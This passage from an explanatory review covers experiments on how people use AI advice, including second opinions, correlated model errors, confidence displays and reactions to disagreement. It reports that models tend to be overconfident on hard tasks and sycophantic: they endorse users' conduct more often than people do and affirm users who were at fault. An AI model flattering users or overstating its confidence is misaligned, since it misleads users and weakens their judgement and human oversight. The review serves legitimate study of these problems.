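People were no more likely to follow the AI's advice when a second opinion supported it, but they were less likely to follow it when a second opinion contradicted it, whether the advice was right or wrong.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. But the judgements were the same human ones as before, so the experiment shows only how people respond to the label, not what happens when two models share errors. A real second AI would probably contradict the first less often, which would reduce both needless doubts and useful warnings.

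The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request a second opinion. Among everyone with this option, under-reliance still rose, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant. Only about a third of participants made a request. Lu and colleagues then matched 31 people who had requested opinions from the workers who usually agreed with the AI with similar people who lacked the option. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Under-reliance did rise among the 44 people who requested opinions from the workers who usually disagreed with the AI.

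The evidence that asking for help only when in doubt works is weak, though the approach makes sense. The researchers chose the matched comparison after seeing the main results, and people who ask for second opinions may differ from others in ways that matching on age or education misses. Participants were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. When the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, participants who made requests did so on 51% of the reviews it got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

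### Choosing, averaging and false consensus

When the answers are numbers, people can average them instead of voting. If the true value is 100 and two advisers say 90 and 120, their average of 105 is closer than either. If they say 110 and 120, the average of 115 is closer than 120 but not as close as 110. Averaging therefore protects people who don't know which adviser is better, and it helps most when errors fall on opposite sides of the truth.

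Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often choose one of two opinions even when averaging would do better. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight other estimates and found that, when revising their own, they discounted those far from their first answer. Distant estimates are sometimes mistakes, but they are also the most useful for correcting an error.

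The case for averaging is weaker when the advisers are AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. If three equally accurate forecasters have an error correlation of 0.77 and no overall bias, averaging reduces their typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

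Shared errors also make it more reasonable to choose a single adviser. When two estimates are unbiased and independent, averaging them beats using the better adviser alone as long as the worse adviser's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. When the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.77, that limit falls to 1.13. An overseer with good records showing that one model is clearly more accurate may therefore be right to use that model alone, even though relying on one adviser reduces accuracy when the advisers are human.

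People don't seem to adjust for this dependence, and may even adjust in the opposite direction. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and put some trust in agreement that exists only because the opinions depend on one another. According to the method quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants made an estimate, saw three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. In half the trials, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. In the other half, the screen said that they came from those closest to the participant's own.

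Yaniv and colleagues reported at a 2008 conference that participants became more confident after seeing estimates selected for being close to their own answers, even though estimates chosen this way can't confirm an answer. Randomly selected estimates did not make participants more confident, but these independent opinions led to more accurate judgements than the selected ones did.

The same conditions can arise with AI without any notice to the user. If someone reveals their view to three sycophantic models, all three may agree with it. Someone who keeps only the answers they like produces a similar consensus. Participants in the experiment gained confidence despite an on-screen notice, so warning people that AI answers are not independent may not be enough.

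Forming a view first can make it harder to combine opinions. Yaniv et al. (2012) found in three studies that people who could not form their own estimate beforehand made better use of others' opinions but were less confident in the result. This complicates the usual advice that overseers answer before looking at the AI's output. An independent first answer helps catch errors that all the models share, but it may also lead the overseer to dismiss the model that disagrees with them most.

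## How does expressed confidence change the weight people give to AI advice?

An AI's answer often conveys a level of confidence through a percentage, a phrase like "I'm not sure", or a fluent explanation with no hint of doubt. Someone who asks once and sees no conflicting answer may have little else to judge the advice by. Whether expressed confidence helps depends on how well it matches the model's accuracy (its calibration) and on how people use it.

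### When should confidence matter?

Suppose two advisers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. The candid adviser claims 90% confidence in 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, 25 of which are right. The overconfident adviser claims 90% confidence in all 100 answers.

Someone who would get 65% of the questions right alone should follow the candid adviser on the first 50 questions and their own judgement on the other 50, for an expected 45 + 32.5 = 77.5 right answers. With the overconfident adviser, the best they can do is follow every answer and get 70. The advisers are equally accurate, but only the candid one's confidence helps the person decide which answers to follow, so choosing the adviser who sounds surer would lead to fewer right answers.

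An adviser who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and often measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The candid adviser's AUC is 0.74, while the overconfident adviser's is 0.5, no better than chance.

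Expressed confidence is also useful only to someone who has a better alternative to some of the advice. If the person in the example were right 35% of the time alone, they should follow the candid adviser even on the 50% questions. They would then get 70 answers right, the same as with the overconfident adviser.

Current models are overconfident to some extent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones, where an overseer most needs a warning that the advice may be wrong.

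### The confidence heuristic

People often assume that someone who seems more confident knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who was right, as is the case for many overseers.

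The same two researchers had already shown that the heuristic applies only to some expressions of uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), they ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events using advice. Participants rated advisers who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that participants disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

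The 2023 paper tested whether people also follow uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made forecasts, mostly about sports results, and then saw a best guess, which came from a statistical model in ten of the studies. Some saw only the guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In the sports studies, the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own forecast. In the one that measured weight on advice, the interval raised that weight by 0.03 to 0.04.

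A person can use a well-calibrated interval to work out how much weight to give advice. If the advice's errors follow a bell curve, a 75% interval of plus or minus 15 points implies a standard deviation of about 13. Someone whose own errors have a standard deviation of 15 should give that advice a weight of 15² / (15² + 13²) = 0.57. If the interval were twice as wide, the best weight would fall to 0.25.

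Gaertig and Simmons's results don't show whether people adjust in this way. The effect was similar for 75% and 95% intervals, but these can describe the same precision, so people had no reason to treat them differently. The effect was also similar when the researchers distorted the advice at random. An interval therefore seems to make advice slightly more persuasive whether or not the advice is good.

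### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on doubt in AI answers. 404 online workers in the US answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For others, the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

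| | No AI | AI without doubt | AI with first-person doubt | AI with impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI significantly less and were significantly more accurate when it expressed doubt in the first person than when it never expressed doubt. Impersonal doubt moved both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. When they compared the two wordings directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly, so the results don't establish that first-person wording works better.

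A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, shows how often participants were right depending on whether the AI was.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
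| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Impersonal doubt seems to have affected only the answers that contained it, while first-person doubt seems to have also made people warier of the AI's other wrong answers. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This also matches Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of an adviser who is unsure, but don't mind hearing that an outcome is uncertain.

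Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It still helped more on wrong answers than it hurt on right ones, probably because it prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 23% reported searching the internet when an answer expressed no doubt and 34% when it did.

Expressing doubt at random would do harm if the AI were more accurate. First-person doubt raised users' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, the gains and losses would cancel out for answers with a 74% chance of being right, or 57% for impersonal doubt. An AI that is right 90% of the time should therefore express doubt only about the answers most likely to be wrong, which it can do only if its confidence reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

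Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants who saw its answers were no more accurate than those who had no AI. This comparison is weak evidence about real systems because the AI in the experiment was right only half the time.

### Where should an interface show uncertainty?

A long answer can mix near-certain claims with guesses, so a single warning about the whole answer may be too crude. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed marks of uncertainty help. They gave 192 people in the US eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none had a medical job. Again, half the answers were wrong.

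One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw one percentage for the whole answer.

| | No marks | Marks on words | Marks on linked claims | Mark on whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
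| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI by almost 6 points whether it was right or wrong, so people became more accepting but no more selective. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such marks reassure people. If a few words are red, the rest may look safe. But the probability of a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. When "large" and "big" would both fit, a model gives each a fairly low probability even if the claim is certainly true, and it can give a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

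Marks on linked claims didn't change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". People seem to have used the diagram instead of checking, even though its percentages came from the same model as the answer.

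People were less confident in their own answers when linked claims were marked, and the drop was smaller when the whole answer had a single mark. Lower confidence may be an improvement, since people were right only about 65% of the time, but none of the displays significantly changed their accuracy.

The four groups differed in more than the position of the marks. The diagram contained extra arguments, and the researchers calculated confidence differently for each display. They did this because real systems differ in the same way, but nobody can tell how much of each effect came from position alone. Participants were also more sceptical from the start than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When they saw no sign of doubt from the AI, they agreed with it 67% of the time rather than 81%, so there was less excess trust for a warning to remove.

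### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to make people more careful. The 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made helpful and unhelpful advice about equally common.

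One version added a disclaimer asking people to verify the information. Another highlighted improbable words. A third withheld the final answer, so people had to work out which option the argument supported or finish the calculation themselves. The table shows results for the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Withheld answer |
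|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected unhelpful advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Average of the two rates | 55% | 63.5% | 57% | 60.5% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

The last row shows Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice. Only the disclaimer raised it significantly. Highlighting and withholding made people reject more unhelpful advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice.

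The ratio can be misleading. Someone who followed 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice would have a ratio of 2, higher than any group's, despite ignoring 90% of the helpful advice. The average of the two rates avoids this problem and also ranks the disclaimer highest.

The evidence that the disclaimer worked is still weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and the paper reports 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number, so one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. The logic results also come from only two questions. The disclaimer didn't improve the ratio on the bean task, and no version significantly changed people's overall accuracy on either task. Because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, people couldn't use it to judge which advice to doubt. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it over time.

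Withholding the answer made people less likely to use helpful advice. On the bean task, they moved at least slightly towards helpful advice 91% of the time when they saw the AI's number and 67% of the time when they had to calculate it. They also spent much longer on the advice when they had to calculate the number.

People's own confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. If an overseer feels surer after consulting an AI, that isn't evidence that they used its advice well.

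### What do readers infer from an explanation?

Most AI answers contain no explicit doubt, so people have to guess how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these guesses with the probabilities that models gave their own answers internally, which users normally can't see. In two sets of experiments, 301 people in the US read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

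The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, about as good as the candid adviser's, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants' estimates. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their explanations. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting errors. The AUC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length affected people much as expressed confidence does, although it does not indicate accuracy.

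Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as when an answer with low internal confidence came with low-confidence wording. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Participants had little specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell when an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to improve on it. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why even random expressions of doubt helped them. An overseer who knows the subject, or has time to check, should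 gain more from well-calibrated confidence than these participants did.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested different kinds of explanation on people who couldn't check the answers. Groups of 25 school leavers judged whether an AI had correctly solved hard science and maths problems. Their figures imply that an explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from 53% to 58%. An explanation with arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

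People who saw two-sided explanations were right in 60.4% of their judgements, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. But people who saw the model's full reasoning were also right 60.4% of the time, so the data don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups were so small that even the difference between 60.4% and 53.8% could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations look promising, but in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, they did no better than a search engine.

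### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline to answer a question, which is sometimes the best response. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

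In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
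| Prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own, as well as supplying answers where they had none. Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

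Having money at stake made people more careful. When they had access to AI, they asked for advice less often and were right more often. But in the experiment with reminders, people with AI still got about 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

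Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose experience suggests that AI is right about three quarters of the time could reasonably give its answer with about 76% confidence. Several newer models answered most of these questions correctly. With a reliable AI, fewer "I don't know" responses might mean that people had learned the answer.

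In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people rarely stayed uncertain once they saw the AI's answer, even when they hadn't asked for it. This matters for overseers whose job includes referring difficult cases to someone else. A reviewer who would otherwise have referred a third of cases may instead decide nearly all of them and feel surer about each. The experiments didn't vary how confident the AI sounded, so we don't know whether an answer that began with "I'm not sure" would have preserved more of people's doubt.

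### Can agreement between runs serve as a confidence score?

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model may express high confidence and still reverse its recommendation when asked again. Software could ask a model the same question ten times and report how many answers matched, a figure that can differ from the model's stated confidence.

Evidence is mixed on how well agreement between a model's runs predicts accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models under 30 experimental conditions. Agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed more between answers with high and low agreement than between answers with high and low stated confidence. Agreement also had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated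 probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For comparison, the candid adviser has a Brier score of 0.17 and the overconfident one has a score of 0.25. Measuring agreement took about ten times as much computing.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using two models and a few runs. Stated confidence was informative in both models, but agreement between runs was a poor substitute because separate runs often repeated the same error. Averaging the two signals didn't work reliably across models either.

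Differences between models may explain some of the conflict. Ding found that agreement was most useful for mid-range models, whose answers still vary, and least reliable for the strongest model tested, which was often consistently wrong. If nearly every question gets ten matching answers, the agreement score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In Cicek and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini, the model was right much more often when all ten runs agreed, but agreement was still a limited guide to accuracy. Sorting the hypotheses by whether the runs agreed gives an AUC of only about 0.61. Showing "100% agreement" as "100% confident" would also overstate the model's accuracy by 16 points. A better display would show 84%, the model's past accuracy on similar questions when all its runs agreed.

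No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people would use such a score well, but related results are not encouraging. The single percentage in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment didn't improve decisions. According to Palod and colleagues, an older experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' supplementary results, visible contradictions likewise changed several measures of reliance but had no reliable effect on participants' accuracy, despite the accuracy effect mentioned earlier.

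People might also read "ten out of ten" as ten independent confirmations. Some participants in Swoopes and colleagues' study found ten similar answers reassuring in this way.

Agreement may be more useful for deciding what to check than for telling people how much to trust an answer. If GPT-5 mini judged 100 such hypotheses, about 20 of its answers would be wrong. A reviewer with time to check 13 would find two or three errors by choosing at random, and about six by choosing the 13 or so on which the model's answers were mixed.

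## What do people do when the AI disagrees with them?

People who form a view before they read an AI's answer can judge the answer by whether it matches their view, as well as by how confident it sounds. Someone who takes a mismatch to mean that they are wrong will tend to change their answer, while someone who takes it to mean that the AI is a poor adviser will tend to keep their answer and trust the AI less afterwards. When an AI is inconsistent, the disagreement may also be partly chance, because the same model might have agreed if the person had asked a minute later.

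### Is the person wrong, or the adviser?

Usually a disagreement is some evidence for both readings. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question and then hears from an unfamiliar adviser. They think the adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time), and the adviser disagrees with them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives these results:

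| Confidence in own answer before | Confidence in own answer after | Chance that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 39% | 46% |
| 80% | 63% | 34% |
| 95% | 89% | 22% |

The more confident a person is in their own answer, the more a disagreement counts against the adviser. Someone who is 95% sure should keep their answer and suspect that the adviser is useless, while someone with no view should take the adviser's answer and has no reason to think less of the adviser.

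Discounting an adviser who disagrees is reasonable for people whose confidence is justified. For others it can be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Overconfidence is one cause. If someone feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time when they feel that way, disagreement from an adviser who is also right 70% of the time should leave them at 50%, not 89%.

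Another cause is counting the same disagreement twice. The person who was 80% sure might first take the disagreement as a sign that the adviser is probably useless, and then use that low opinion as a reason to ignore the advice. This would leave them 70% sure instead of 63%.

People can also react too strongly to agreement. Disagreement should move confidence further than agreement does when both sides are right more often than not, because it is the less likely outcome. If the person who was 80% sure had heard the adviser agree, their confidence should have risen 10 points to 90%, compared with a fall of 17 points after a disagreement. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that found the reverse. People could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's, and agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered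 it. They also took account of how strong the partner's opinion was, but only when the partner agreed.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to identify confirmation bias from behaviour. In it, 81 lay people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a spoken recommendation, scripted to confirm or contradict their choice, and chose again. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after contradiction. A warm, human-like voice had the same effect as a flat, machine-like one.

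Much of this pattern, which the researchers describe as confirmation bias, is sensible, because people have no reason to change an answer that the adviser has just supported. The confidence result is also ambiguous, because the second rating applied to the final diagnosis, which was often new. Someone who was 60% sure of one answer to a yes-or-no question, and then switched, could reasonably be 61% sure of the other. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so nobody can tell whether participants changed their minds too often or too rarely.

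### Advice that is far from one's own estimate

When the answer is a number, two estimates can differ by a little or a lot. In the simplest case, where both sides' errors follow bell curves of known width, the best weight to give the advice doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. If the adviser occasionally makes wild errors, the best weight does depend on that distance.

Suppose a person and an adviser are both typically off by about 10, but one time in ten the adviser's estimate is nearly random, with a typical error of 100. When the two estimates are 10 apart, the best weight on the advice is 0.49. That weight falls to 0.44 when they are 30 apart, 0.28 at 40 and 0.07 at 50, because a larger gap is more likely to mean that the adviser has made a large error.

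This reasoning assumes that only the adviser makes very large errors. If the person is equally likely to make them, either one could equally be the cause of a large gap, and the best weight stays at 0.5 however far apart their estimates are. Discounting distant advice is therefore reasonable for an expert using an unreliable tool but a mistake for a beginner using a good one.

People often discount advice that is far from their own initial view, as Yaniv and Milyavsky found with human estimates. According to research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review, advice close to a person's first estimate makes them more confident in it, but this effect shrinks and eventually disappears as the advice gets further from that estimate.

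An experiment on pension choices suggests that people may hardly move toward an AI's recommendation when the decision is about their own preferences. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and then chose again. Someone who began 10 units further from the recommendation than another participant still ended up about 9 units further away. If everyone had moved the same share of the way, that share would have been about 7.5%, and the margin of error includes zero. This is far below the 30% to 45% in Logg and colleagues' estimation tasks. None of the experimental variations, including a written rationale, made a detectable difference. Pension choices depend partly on how much risk a person wants to take, so ignoring a recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake.

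### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Over many cases, disagreement can shape a person's general opinion of an AI. Lu and Yin tested this in three experiments, using the speed-dating predictions described earlier. In the first, 301 people began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. Each participant worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 of the 20 cases but matched most people's answers on either 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants then made ten harder predictions, on which all the models gave identical advice. At no point in the experiment did participants learn whether any answer was right.

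On the harder cases, people who had worked with the most agreeable model switched to its advice more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it more accurate, competent and reliable, although the models were equally accurate.

The design also shows what people can lose by preferring an AI that agrees with them. Most people's confident answers were wrong on six of the 20 cases. The most agreeable model was wrong on the same six, so it could not have corrected those errors. The least agreeable model was right on all six, though it was wrong on six others that most people got right.

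Agreement is still a sensible guide in some circumstances. If a person is right with probability p, a model is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model on 82% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, a difference of about five answers over 20 cases. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 58% and 52%, a difference of about one answer, which is too small to notice. A person who is right less than half the time will agree more with the worse model.

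The formula fails when the person and the model share errors, as in Lu and Yin's experiment. It also fails when a sycophantic AI receives the person's view before answering.

In the second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants who were told 80% then relied on the model more than those who were told 50%, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect on their reliance. Within the 80% group, people who had often disagreed with the model relied on it slightly more than those who had usually agreed, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the people who often disagreed may have concluded that their own answers were poor. The difference fits the first reading of disagreement, since people who know nothing about an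 adviser's record may blame the adviser when they disagree, but may blame themselves once they learn that its record is good.

The third experiment suggests that people also consider which cases they disagree with the model about. Confident disagreements lowered reliance among people who had otherwise agreed with the model on cases they felt sure of, but not among people who had agreed with it on cases they found difficult. This result is less certain because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the rates of agreement comparable.

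These participants were online workers, but, as noted earlier, many overseers get little feedback either.

### Do professionals accept advice selectively?

In one experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review, mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

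Trusting an AI's recommendation more when it matches your own isn't necessarily bias. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is then right in 90% of the cases where they agree and only 37% of those where they disagree, so the clinician should trust matching recommendations more. The danger is that the two may make the same errors, as the AIs in a panel may.

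In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's recommendation matched a wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers call "false confirmation". Surprisingly, the effect was weaker under time pressure. This kind of agreement doesn't show up in a switch fraction, but it may stop a professional from looking again.

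People can also be more willing to follow advice in one direction than the other. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to take advice to grant a defendant bail than advice to deny it. They may have been acting on a view about which mistake is worse, rather than a belief about the particular defendant. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one should require stronger evidence to jail a defendant than to release one.

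*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of research from before modern chatbots, found little sign that professionals who accept advice selectively mainly reject the bad advice. US judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but this typically makes their decisions worse. Police have followed incorrect advice even when their task was to oversee the algorithm and no rule required them to follow it. The review also cites evidence of racial bias in how people use algorithmic advice. A professional who often overrules an AI may therefore be no better at catching its errors than one who rarely does.

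The largest field experiment found almost no response to advice. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), admissions officers at a selective US college reviewed 19,545 applications, each with an algorithmic score. The researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score. This directly tests hidden inconsistency, because the same applicant could get a better or worse score depending on which model was chosen. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

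There are at least two possible explanations. The officers may have given the scores little weight because they had the rest of the application to go on. Or they may have accepted scores that supported their view and dismissed the others, in which case changing a score would also leave the decision unchanged and affect only how sure the officer felt. The experiment measured admissions, so the average result can't distinguish between these explanations.

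Either way, the result contrasts with the moral-advice experiments, in which a single answer substantially changed lay people's judgements. Admissions officers are practised at their task and have much more information about each case. But if the scores contained useful information, officers who were unaffected by arbitrary differences between models were also failing to use that information.

### Does an agreeable AI push people further?

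A sycophantic AI might seem especially dangerous if people resist advice that contradicts them, because it gives them the agreement they respond to. Two large studies published in 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about this.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

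They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots, one set up to endorse their behaviour and the other to disapprove of it.

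| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures show the average rating after an affirming reply minus the average after a disapproving one. People who read affirming replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after affirming replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

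People trusted replies more when they were labelled as coming from a person instead of an AI, but the label did not change the replies' influence. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the affirming and disapproving AIs as equally objective, which suggests they didn't recognise the flattery as a reason for caution.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an agreeable AI makes people's decisions diverge. They recruited 1,510 people in the US and used 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and what a company will earn. Money was at stake in 24 of the 30.

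Each participant faced ten of these decisions and said which way they were leaning on each. They then decided either without AI or after a conversation of up to four minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either ordinary or instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, and it used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

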